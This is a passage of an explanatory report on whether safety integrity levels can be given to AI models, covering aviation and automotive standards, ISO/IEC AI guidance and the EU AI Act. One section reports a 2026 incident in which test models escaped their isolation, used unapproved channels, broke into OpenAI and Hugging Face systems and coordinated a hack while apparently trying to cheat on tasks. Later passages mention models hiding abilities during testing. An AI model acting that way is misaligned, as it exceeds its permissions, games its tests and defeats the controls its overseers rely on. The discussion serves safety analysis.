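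In its brochure, Praxis instead places the analysis after certification, and reports that analysts found significant safety-critical errors in code already certified to level A. It also states that SPARK code had a tenth of the errors of Ada code, which had a tenth of the errors of C. The differences are smaller in German's averages, where SPARK has about a sixth as many anomalies as Ada, and Ada has anywhere from a seventh as many as C to roughly the same number.

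Daniels' account is more convincing. One anomaly every two lines is hard to believe of software whose requirements, design and code had all passed review. Ladkin (2005) recalls agreeing with three other specialists that good practice at the time produced software with fewer than one defect per thousand lines, far below even the averages in German's table. However, Daniels was writing from memory more than twenty years later, and in a second message he allows that some of the software might have been fully verified. He had also quoted German's finding without objection in an earlier paper.

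If Daniels is right, the analysts compared the levels too early. Levels A and B differ mainly in how thorough the testing is and how independent the checkers are, and most of the code had not yet been through that testing and checking. An equal number of anomalies at that stage is almost no evidence about whether level A is worth its extra cost. The analysts did not examine levels C and D, because analysing all of the aircraft's software would have been too expensive, so the comparison leaves out the step between levels where the required work changes most.

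### Evidence from the safety record

Defenders of the aviation standard usually point to its record in service. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) notes that more than 22,000 certified jet aircraft were flying and that investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to software failure. He calls this "comforting and surprising". It is also some evidence for grading itself, since these aircraft carried a good deal of software below level A.

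Whether higher levels make software safer depends heavily on what counts as a software failure. Daniels points out that in most of the recorded incidents the software did exactly what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. He was writing before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, flight control software followed its requirements and repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The crashes are evidence against the claim that the whole process of grading and certification keeps software from causing accidents, though not necessarily against a standard that checks software against requirements.

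Crews also deserve part of the credit for the safety record. In one case Daniels mentions, a faulty air data unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight, and the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. He worries that the industry has relied less on automation than it thinks, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper that followed a 2014 workshop, Graydon and Holloway conclude that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. They are not convinced that the safety record shows the standard works. Careful developers might produce safe software with or without it, so compliance and safety could go together without one causing the other. Assessors also differ in strictness, and a standard that suited older aircraft may suit more complex and autonomous ones less well. Rushby is more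 favourable in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). He thinks the standard seems effective, probably because its requirements are sound and people apply them diligently, but he allows that the industry's safety culture, experience and conservatism may also contribute.

Evidence from use would also take too long to collect here. A program on 500 jets, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 600 years to reach the billion hours associated with level A. Companies can sometimes predict a new product's defect rate from their records of similar products, but they have little reason to publish those records, which could help a competitor or somebody suing them.

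Graydon and Holloway also found no agreement on what it would mean for a standard to work. A standard might limit the uncertainty about how software will behave, or prevent particular mistakes that caused earlier accidents. It might educate developers and keep incompetent ones out of the industry, or give certifiers the authority to refuse a bad product. The rejected C program on the C-130J looks like an example of such a refusal. A comparison of finished software at two levels would miss that benefit, because the worst program would no longer be in the sample.

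Daniels proposes an experiment that doesn't need accident data. One team would verify an existing open-source program to level D. A second team would verify the same program to level C, then extend that work to level B and then level A. Researchers would record the defects found and the effort spent at each stage, which would supply the missing data on how much work each level takes and how much it helps. The experiment would cover only one program, and the two teams may differ in skill.

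### The case against integrity levels

Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced the industrial safety integrity level as a substitute for a probability, and IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the same levels. Critics mainly object that nobody has shown that the methods required at each level achieve that level's failure rate.

Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, observe that developers justify software mainly by citing the process that the standard sets for its level. This shows what people did, but not how the program behaves. McDermid, in *Software Safety*, asks whether the risk varies with the level and examines the advantages of evidence about the product itself. For the pressure vessel's shutdown, process evidence might be a record that two people reviewed the code, while product evidence might be a proof that no sequence of inputs can leave the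 valve closed above the pressure limit.

McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to show that standards reduce accidents, because the skill of engineers and managers also affects the outcome. He suggests a more modest test of whether a scheme of levels is valid, which is that each higher level should leave less uncertainty about faults in the requirements and the code. Experts could first check this on paper, and researchers could then run experiments with students or use company data. He suspects that some standards would fail, including the European railway software standard EN 50128, because of how it states its requirements. A scheme that fails on paper might make developers do more work at higher levels without reducing uncertainty further.

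Another criticism is that buyers can mistake a level for a property of the component, a mistake that brochures for industrial controllers encourage. Budden similarly warns in CrossTalk that a vendor cannot get ready-made avionics software certified in isolation and have the certificate carry over automatically to each new product, and that software advertised as certifiable may not be certifiable to the level the buyer needs.

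One of the best arguments for keeping levels is that they determine which documents a buyer will need. For this reason, Budden's article advises buyers to settle the level before they talk to a vendor. A buyer who asks for level B can expect particular plans, test results and review records, and an assessor can check whether they exist. Without levels, the parties would have to negotiate that list for every component. This benefit does not depend on a correct failure rate, but it does depend on the listed work being useful.

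Companies trying to save money argue that some of the objectives are unnecessary, and they may be right. But Daniels warns that because nobody knows why the standard appears to work, they could remove something that matters and find out only after an accident. For the same reason, it is difficult to copy only parts of the standard for a new technology.

### What a scheme for neural networks would need

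A scheme can allocate effort sensibly even if nobody has demonstrated its failure rates. Suppose a month of review would remove two faults from either a brake controller or a radio, and faults in either are equally likely to cause a failure. The month is better spent on the brakes, because their failure does more harm. A developer can make that choice without knowing how often the brakes will fail, but does need to know that the review removes faults, because a method that removes none wastes money at every level.

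Engineers at least have methods that demonstrably find mistakes in conventional software. According to German, independent reviewers who read the code found about 60% of the anomalies. But a neural network's behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights set by training, and reviewers cannot read those weights for mistakes as they would read a program.

The existing tables of methods are little help because, as Adler and Klaes explain, the development steps for neural networks differ too much from those of ordinary software. They consider adding tables for AI, with methods at each level that are as effective as the conventional ones. But without a measure of how effective the conventional methods are, the writers of an AI table couldn't tell whether its methods matched them.

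Copying the failure rates instead would create a different problem, because models may err too often to meet the strictest ones. Adler and Klaes estimated in 2022 that models for common classification tasks get between one input in 10 and one in 1,000 wrong, even with many of the usual precautions. Not every wrong answer is dangerous, and other equipment may catch some of them. The better models would also fall within the range for SIL 2. But SIL 4 requires between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, so the models' error rates are 10 to 10,000 times too high for that level.

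Adler and Klaes recommend assurance cases instead of fixed tables. An assurance case is a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe, with its evidence and assumptions written out. For a camera that detects workers by their body heat, one assumption would be that the heat is detectable through their clothes, so the factory might have to restrict what people wear. Assurance cases let developers choose methods that suit the system, but they lose much of the convenience Budden describes, because a buyer can no longer name a level and know which documents to expect, and the assessor has to judge each argument on its merits.

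## Can an integrity level be given to a model with no defined use?

Suppliers of car and aircraft parts often start work before they have a buyer, so engineers already have ways to assure a component without knowing its final use. The supplier assumes a use, and the buyer checks that assumption. The maker of a general-purpose model would have to make assumptions about a far wider range of uses, and some hazards can arise before anyone builds a product on the model.

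### Components built before anyone knows their use

ISO 26262 calls such a component a *safety element out of context*. Suppose a company wants to sell the same electric motor to several carmakers. It has no particular car to analyse, so its engineers make one up:

1. They assume a vehicle, such as a family car with one motor driving each rear wheel.
2. They assume the hazard and the level that a carmaker's own analysis would produce. A motor that suddenly brakes one wheel at speed could spin the car, so they assume ASIL D.
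3. They derive requirements for the motor and write down what the rest of the car must do, such as cutting the power within a tenth of a second of a fault signal.
4. They develop the motor to ASIL D and deliver it with the evidence and a list of *assumptions of use*, which are the conditions they took for granted.
5. The carmaker, known as the integrator, analyses the hazards of the real car and checks each assumption against it.
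6. If an assumption is false, the carmaker changes the car, asks for a different motor, or shows that the difference does no harm.

If the real car takes half a second to cut the power, it may spin even when the motor meets all its requirements. The supplier's ASIL D rating therefore depends on a condition that only the carmaker can check.

Even a motor is hard to give an integrity level when its exact use is undefined, according to McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. One of them advised on a flat motor for electric vehicles that carmakers might fit in four layouts: one at each wheel, one on the rear axle with one at each front wheel, one on the rear axle alone, or one at each rear wheel. A fault that brakes a whole axle presumably affects the car differently from one that brakes a single wheel, so the engineers had to analyse every layout. They found this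 harder than working with an actual design.

Aviation has a similar arrangement for integrated modular avionics, the shared hardware that often runs many functions on modern airliners. Under DO-297, the guidance for such systems, a supplier can gain acceptance for the computing platform first. Each application, the platform and applications together, and the installation in the aircraft are accepted later. The platform's developers may not know which applications it will run, but they can guarantee each one its own memory and share of processing time, so that a fault in the cabin lighting software cannot stop the flight displays.

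Companies also sell operating systems that an assessor has already certified for use in functions up to ASIL D or SIL 3. The certificate comes with a safety manual that lists, for example, the processors to use, the features to leave off and the faults that other parts of the system must catch. Like the industrial controllers with a systematic capability, such an operating system has no safety function until somebody builds a product on it.

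A platform or an operating system can go into very different products because its developer guarantees little about it. For example, testers don't need to know whether programs steer a car or play music to check that one cannot write to another's memory. A model's developer could make similar guarantees about response times or output format. But buyers mostly care whether the answers are right, and a developer cannot test that without knowing roughly what the questions will be.

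### One model in four settings

Suppose four companies build products on the same unmodified language model. The software matrix in MIL-STD-882E would give each product an index from 1 (the strictest) to 5.

| Setting | Example of a failure | Who or what can step in | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing aid | A clumsy or false sentence in a letter | The user, who reads the draft | 5 |
| Hospital triage | A patient with a deadly infection ranked as not urgent | A nurse, if there is time | 3 if nurses assess every patient anyway, 1 if they must act on the ranking at once |
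| Plant control | A relief valve held shut while the pressure rises | An operator or an independent shutdown, if the plant has them | 1 if the model works the valve alone, 2 if an operator must complete each command and backups cover every hazardous condition |
| Agent with access to a company's computers | Deleted records or misused passwords | Whoever monitors the agent, if they notice in time | 3 if the worst loss is marginal, 1 if it is catastrophic and the agent acts alone |

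The model is the same in every row, yet the index values cover most of the scale. The index can also change within a row while the software stays the same. For example, nurses in the triage department may assess every patient themselves on a quiet night and use the model's ranking only as a second opinion, but they may have to rely on the ranking when the department is crowded.

The agent is the hardest of the four products to grade. In the other three, the integrator decides what the model is connected to, and those connections stay the same until a person changes them. But an agent that can run commands may find files, accounts and machines that the integrator never listed. If an engineer grades the agent as office software, that grade might be right at first but become wrong once the agent finds a password for the building's fire alarms.

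Braband and Schäbe say that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them. This fits the writing aid well, but it fits the agent only if someone can follow what it is doing, which becomes unrealistic if the agent takes thousands of actions an hour.

### Grading for the worst plausible use

One answer is to give the model the strictest level that any plausible use would require, much as car engineers do when a component serves several functions. The developer would then have to treat the model as a plant controller, because somebody might connect it to a pressure vessel.

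The rule is cautious, but it gives up most of the savings that grading is meant to bring. If one customer in a thousand relies on the model for safety, the other 999 pay for evidence they do not need. The developer may also be unable to meet the level, however much it spends. Adler and Klaes put the error rates of common classification models far above what SIL 4 permits, and a language model in a plant would have to handle harder questions than most classifiers do. A law that required the top level would either keep general-purpose models off the market or push assessors to certify models that do not meet it.

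The rule also fails to distinguish between models. A customer can connect a valve to a small model that runs on a phone as easily as to the largest model on the market, so both get the top level. If every model gets the same level, the level cannot help a developer or regulator decide where to spend effort.

Much also depends on what counts as "plausible". A hundredfold uncertainty about demand moved the chemical plant's shutdown by two levels, and nobody knows, even to within a factor of a hundred, how often customers of a general-purpose model will rely on it to prevent an explosion. Meeting the top level would also prove little about a use the developer had not considered. For example, a model that passed demanding tests on adult patients might still misjudge children.

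### Assuming a limited set of uses

The developer could instead assume some uses, as the motor company did. Khlaaf proposes a version of this that borrows the *operational design domain* from automated driving, where it describes the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. A car may be fit to drive itself on a highway in clear weather but not in a city or in snow.

She adapts the idea to AI with five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the assets at stake. For the triage product, the description would cover which hospital departments use it, who reads the ranking, how patient data reaches the model, and which groups of patients the model might serve badly. Analysts would then look for hazards within those limits.

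Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, even when several uses share a risk, because its causes and consequences can differ between them. For instance, a false statement about a drug does different harm in a novel than in a prescription. She thinks it would be unproductive to assume that developers must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

The number of assessments could still grow quickly. Khlaaf gives 17 application areas as examples, from arts to defence. If a model had five distinct uses in each, its developer would need 85 assessments, and might have to revisit them all when it released a new version. A small supplier that sells only to hospitals could manage the assessments for its product, but that product would barely count as general-purpose.

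Each assessment would also lack an estimate of how likely harm is. Khlaaf explains that the design of a learned model determines how it learns, not what it learns, and she leaves estimating the likelihood of harm to future research. A hospital could therefore use her method to identify which hazards to worry about, but not to estimate how often they will occur.

The assumptions must also hold in practice. A motor company can ask a carmaker how it mounted the motor, but a model's developer may sell access to millions of people and see little of what they do with the answers. If it publishes the model for download, it may see nothing. The developer can forbid plant control in its terms of use, and honest customers will probably comply. Attackers won't, so a list of permitted uses gives little protection against deliberate misuse.

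### Grading only the finished system

If the integrity level depends on the use, the simplest answer may be to assign it only once a use is defined. Braband and Schäbe's black-box method works this way, so a hospital or plant can find the required safety integrity level (SIL) without knowing anything about the model inside the system.

The difficulty comes when engineers have to show that the model meets the SIL. Braband and Schäbe suggest giving the AI part of the permitted failure probability. At SIL 1, where the limit is 0.1, they allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI. Since engineers estimate the AI's error rate from a limited sample, they must also allow for the estimate being wrong:

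0.05 = estimated error rate + allowance for a misleading sample = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

The calculation is for a very simple classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement, and it assumes a known statistical distribution of the measurements. The paper calls the example academic and acknowledges that even this case involves complicated mathematics. A language model has a vast number of possible inputs, and nobody knows their distribution in advance.

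The method also depends on context at this stage, because Braband and Schäbe require the training data to represent the conditions of use and every copy of the system to operate in a similar environment. Fifty plants of the same design might meet these requirements, but one model that serves novelists, nurses and plant operators at once cannot. Under the black-box argument, then, each finished product can be given a level, but the model cannot.

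When the demonstration is too hard, they see two options. The integrator can show that a failure would have no critical consequences, as with the writing aid. Otherwise, it can add a simple conventional system that has the necessary SIL, checks every dangerous decision and blocks those that would cause harm. For the pressure vessel, this could be a switch that opens the valve at 2.6 bar whatever the model commands, and the SIL would then apply to the switch.

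Such a switch works because a single measurement shows when the vessel is in danger, and triage has no such measurement. A simple rule could catch some mistakes, such as ranking a patient with very low blood pressure as not urgent, but a rule that caught every mistake would make the model unnecessary. The agent is no easier to check, because commands that are harmless individually can together cause harm.

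Grading only finished systems rests on the principle that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software alone. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) takes this principle from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. By Dobbe's account, she holds that calling software safe means nothing without the context in which it operates.

Dobbe supports this by separating safety from reliability, which is how consistently a component does its job. Engineers can measure a model's reliability by itself, but he argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A face recognition system that makes no mistakes can help an oppressive government find its victims. A weather model that is sometimes wrong can be safe enough for aviation, because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

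He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical products should use simpler models instead. His advice seems sound for plant control, where conventional controllers already work. It is less helpful to a hospital that wants a system to read free-text notes, because simpler software may read them badly.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how knowing a model's use can show which errors to look for. Researchers had trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They knew from the clinical setting that a sudden large change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. Someone grading the model without a hospital in mind would have had no reason to count these changes. The model recommended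 one in 35% of cases, whereas doctors had made one in 3% of the same cases. After the researchers changed the training to penalize such changes, the model's rate fell to 8%.

Grading only finished systems makes the integrator responsible for a component it did not build and usually cannot inspect. Adler and Klaes suggest a chain of assurance cases, in which the supplier states what it guarantees about its component and under which conditions, the manufacturer builds its own case on those guarantees, and the company that operates the product checks the remaining conditions on site. They also suggest measuring after release whether the assumptions hold. For example, a hospital could record how often nurses overrule the ranking and investigate if they almost never do.

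The chain requires suppliers to share information that they may consider a trade secret. Adler and Klaes note that a supplier could share only the guarantees in its case and hide the rest, but other companies would then be less able to find flaws in the reasoning. A model developer with thousands of business customers might also lack the time and incentive to work through each customer's assumptions.

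Integrators who look only at their own product can also miss what McDermid and colleagues call *common mode failures*, in which systems that share a design fail together. Suppose a hospital's triage tool and the regional ambulance service's dispatch tool use the same model. Each organisation may count on the other to catch its mistakes, but if the model misreads a certain description of a heart attack, both tools will probably misread it. Neither organisation would find this problem in its hazard analysis unless it knew which model the other had bought.

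### How the ISO/IEC documents classify AI

The international documents on AI and functional safety also start from the role that AI has in a product. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, covers three arrangements:

- AI works inside a safety function, as when a network recognizes pedestrians for an emergency brake.
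- A safety function without AI guards equipment that AI controls, as the switch on the pressure vessel does.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function, for example to write the software for the switch.

TR 5469 also classifies each case on two scales. *Usage levels* run from A to D and reflect how directly the AI can affect a safety function. A model that operates the relief valve by itself would be at A1, the top level, and the writing aid would be at D. *Technology classes* reflect how well engineers know how to assure that kind of AI. They can develop and review class I AI with the existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify, and class III covers AI for which they cannot identify an adequate set of methods. A large language model would probably fall into class III for a task as open as triage.

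Neither scale replaces the SIL, because neither measures how much harm a failure would cause. A model controlling a fairground ride and a model controlling a reactor could both be in level A1 and class III.

A three-part technical specification, TS 22440, is to follow the report. The first part, which matters most to developers, will contain requirements, whereas a technical report can only inform. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry for this part, lists the same three arrangements and says that engineers should use the document together with the functional safety standards for their field. The required integrity level would therefore still come from standards such as IEC 61508, which base it on a hazard analysis of a particular product. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for the second part, describes guidance on the same topics. The third part gives examples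 and was still a committee draft when a round of votes and comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

All three arrangements depend on an existing safety function, so they suit the plant and perhaps the hospital, but not a model that nobody has yet put into a product.

### Hazards that come with the model

Some hazards are use-dependent. A wrong triage ranking, for example, is dangerous only because a hospital relies on it, and the hazard disappears if the hospital goes back to its old procedure. Other hazards are model-borne, meaning the model brings them into almost any product. The model may help attackers, for instance by finding weaknesses in a computer network. If it has tools, it may also take actions its operators have not authorized.

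The writing aid shows why the difference matters. It got the most lenient index in the table because no safety function depends on it. But if its underlying model can write malicious software and the safeguards are weak, a criminal can use the writing aid to produce it. The index is correct for what it measures, but it doesn't account for this more serious hazard.

In July 2026, AI models caused damage through unauthorized actions, and the model mainly responsible was not part of any product. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several of its models on cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got around the controls, communicated through unapproved channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging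 Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of the activity.

OpenAI thinks a main cause was that the models were looking for ways to cheat on their test tasks, including some that none of its models had ever solved. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated separately and spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. OpenAI still had not disclosed some things, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), so the public account may be incomplete.

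The incident shows that a model's own actions can make an assumption of use false. OpenAI's staff had assumed that the models in its tests could not reach the internet, much as the motor company assumed that the car would cut the power in time. A carmaker may fail to meet the motor company's assumption, but the motor will not alter the car to cause that failure. An integrator that connects a capable agent to its computers therefore needs more than a single check that the assumed conditions hold. It also needs evidence that the agent will not, or cannot, break them.

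Someone who shares Dobbe's view could reply that the incident supports him. The tests were also a context, with equipment, shared services, staff who watched for alarms, and tasks that may have been impossible. If the isolation had held, the same model would have done no damage outside it. This seems right, and it means that the developer's own laboratory is the first system that needs a hazard analysis. But it also means that nobody can wait for a downstream product before starting that analysis.

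Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a similar point about safety cases for advanced AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They complain that many of these cases try to justify a model only when it is ready for deployment, mainly by showing that tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they argue, a product is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. For AI, those decisions would include what to train a model on and whether to pursue a design that makes its reasoning harder to follow. The paper predates the incident, but its argument would also apply to OpenAI's choice of test conditions.

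### Grading the model by its abilities

Because some hazards come from the model itself, a developer could grade it by what it can do. Capability thresholds are based on this idea, and they let testers start as soon as the model exists instead of waiting for a product. The main difficulty is testing well enough to find the model's real abilities.

McDermid and colleagues doubt that such a grade measures risk in the engineering sense. They conclude that the abilities Google DeepMind watches for, such as a model's ability to acquire resources to run more copies of itself, are neither hazards nor failure modes. A model that works autonomously could do harm, search for signs of cancer, or do something trivial like fill a disk with pictures of cats. In their view, nobody can assess the benefit or risk without knowing the application.

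They compare these abilities to what aviation engineers call *particular risks*, events with far-reaching consequences for the rest of the aircraft. If an engine bursts, the fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers assume that the engine will burst one day and route the lines so that no single burst cuts all of them, rather than trying to predict each fragment's path. The equivalent for a model would be to assume that it will sometimes help an attacker or exceed its instructions, and to limit what it can reach. A developer can do part of this work without knowing the final product, though the integrator controls most of what the model can reach.

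Habli and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the McDermid paper, try to accommodate both sides of the argument. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) method links four arguments: that the use of the AI is ethically acceptable, that the whole system is safe, that a model built for one purpose meets the system's requirements for it, and that a general-purpose model's abilities do not lead to unacceptable outcomes. The triage product could need all four, because a hospital might adapt a general model to its own patients.

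As a compromise for the general-purpose model, they want developers to establish with high confidence that it does not behave in ways that are worrying in any context, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight. They would not call a model that behaves this way "unsafe", since safety depends on the context. They want developers to assess the safety risk once it is known where the model will be used.

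This answers Dobbe and Leveson quite well. A developer can check whether a model tries to evade monitoring without claiming that the model is safe, just as the maker of an operating system can check that programs stay out of each other's memory. The high confidence is harder to get. If a model hides its abilities during testing, the tests are unlikely to reveal it. Engineers can inspect the design that provides memory protection, but the developers of a large model mostly have to infer its behaviour from samples.

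Habli and colleagues also point out that a model's abilities aren't enough to cause harm. Even if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, somebody would still need the intention and the materials. Model-borne hazards therefore also have a context, but that context is society as a whole. The developer can study it before release, because the same criminals and laboratories will exist whichever product uses the model.

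A grade based on dangerous abilities is almost no guide to hazards that depend on how a model is used. A model with no skill in hacking or biology could get the most lenient grade and still rank a dying patient last in hospital triage. The two kinds of risk may even move in opposite directions, because more capable models will probably make fewer triage mistakes and give attackers better help. One scale cannot represent both, and a hospital that chose the model with the most lenient grade might have more patients ranked in the wrong order.

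## How does the EU AI Act sort AI systems and models by risk?

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains. This roughly matches the split between use-dependent and model-borne hazards. The rules for systems cover what can go wrong when somebody relies on AI for a particular job, while the strictest rules for models cover dangers that a model could bring into any product.

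A product and the model inside it can therefore be in very different categories. For example, a hiring tool built on a small model is subject to strict requirements, even if the model's developer has few duties. The reverse is true of a writing aid built on the most capable model on the market.

### How the Act sorts systems

The Act sorts systems mainly by *intended purpose*, the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

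| Category | What puts a system there | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A practice listed in Article 5, such as scoring people on their social behaviour | Nobody may sell or use it for that practice |
| High-risk | A safety role in a regulated product, or a use listed in Annex III (Article 6) | Articles 8–15 for the system, 16–22 for its provider, 26 for deployers |
| Transparency | It talks to people or generates content (Article 50) | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, label deepfakes, mark generated content |
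| The rest | Everything else | Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) |

The categories can overlap, so a high-risk chatbot also has to tell people that it is a chatbot.

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), applies if the system is a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product before sale. Section A of that annex includes medical devices, lifts, toys and pressure equipment. Section B includes cars, aircraft and trains, and hardly any of the Act's duties apply to these products directly. Legislators are supposed to write similar requirements into each industry's own rules, so the industries that use ASILs and DALs largely keep their own methods. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery to Section B.

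Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, whatever product the AI is in. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

A system on this list is not considered high-risk under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task such as sorting files by date. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that uses the exception must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but legislators kept it, according to *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, a law firm's article on Mondaq.

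The provider of a high-risk system must:

- manage its risks throughout its life (Article 9) and check the quality of the training data (Article 10);
- keep technical documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12);
- give deployers usable instructions (Article 13) and make human oversight possible (Article 14);
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15);
- run a quality management system (Article 17);
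- show that the system meets the requirements before selling it (Article 43), then monitor it and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73).

Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and watch how it performs.

### How the Act sorts models

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model has systemic risk.

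Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if training took more than 10^25 operations, a figure the Commission can revise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

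- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, along with the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach, which is presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and its number of end users.

Reach is the only one of these that resembles exposure in a hazard analysis, but it is a crude measure. Ten thousand companies that use a model to edit letters count the same as ten thousand that use it to control equipment.

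Article 55 gives developers of systemic-risk models four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation among the risks they must consider. Many developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, though Meta has not signed it (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

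### One model in three sets of hands

Suppose a developer releases a model with systemic risk, and a software company builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. The developer has the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The software company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III lists this use and ranking applicants normally involves profiling them. It also becomes the provider of the model, but only if it retrains the model heavily. The Commission's indicative threshold for this is a third of the original training compute.

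The software company must do something close to a hazard analysis. It might find that the tool ranks people lower for gaps in employment, which would disadvantage parents and people who have been ill. It must reduce this risk, document what it did and tell employers what to look out for. For employment tools, the provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider needs to check the analysis before the tool goes on sale. An employer that buys the tool is a deployer and must tell applicants that it uses AI in the decision.

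Under Article 25(1), an organisation can take on a provider's duties in three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third could apply to a hotel whose manager pastes 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks it for the best ten. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law firm's blog post, applies it to organisations that use general-purpose tools for a listed purpose, including those that create an agent to sift CVs.

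On that reading, the hotel needs a risk management system, technical documentation, a declaration of conformity and an entry in the EU database for a chatbot it cannot inspect. It will probably do none of this, and its manager may not know the rule exists. The rule does assign responsibility for the new use, but to the party that knows least about the model.

The chatbot's developer may also be responsible. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they require providers of multi-purpose systems to describe the different uses so that each can be assessed, and providers cannot rely on a disclaimer if people are realistically going to use the system for a high-risk purpose. If thousands of managers rank CVs with the chatbot, its developer might be the provider of a high-risk system. The guidelines would not bind the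 courts, and it is unclear how common a use must be to count as realistic.

### Where knowledge of hazards can be lost

In the car industry, the maker of a motor tells the carmaker how it assumes the motor will be used, and the carmaker checks those assumptions. The AI Act also requires companies to pass on information, but there are gaps at several points.

The developer must give the software company enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and information about its training data, but does not list test results. Under Annex XI, the developer of a systemic-risk model puts its evaluation results in the documentation it keeps for the authorities. If those results showed that the model underrates text by non-native speakers, the software company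 would need to know, but would find out only if the developer considered this a limitation worth passing on.

Article 25(4) should help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Digital Omnibus names AI models among the supplies this covers and makes breaches subject to fines. Free open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. This is awkward for a company that downloads an open model, because the developer may not know who is using it and nobody may be available to sign an agreement.

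The hotel is worse off because it may get no help from the chatbot's original provider. When an organisation becomes a provider under Article 25(1), the original provider must normally share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the amended Article 25(2) removes this duty if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could be enough. This exemption is reasonable in one respect, since no developer could help every hotel that ignored its instructions. But it cuts off information for the uses that depart furthest from what the developer planned for.

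An employer that notices the tool rejecting qualified older applicants must also tell the software company and the authorities if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. The software company must then correct the tool and warn its other customers. These duties do not expressly require the company to tell the model's developer, so a dozen other hiring tools built on the same model might keep the same fault, which is the common mode failure that McDermid and colleagues described.

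Supervision is also split between the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the model, and a national authority, which normally oversees the hiring tool. If the national authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Where one company makes both the model and the tool, the Digital Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of both in most fields, which should end this split for the largest developers' own products.

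### What the Act takes from hazard analysis

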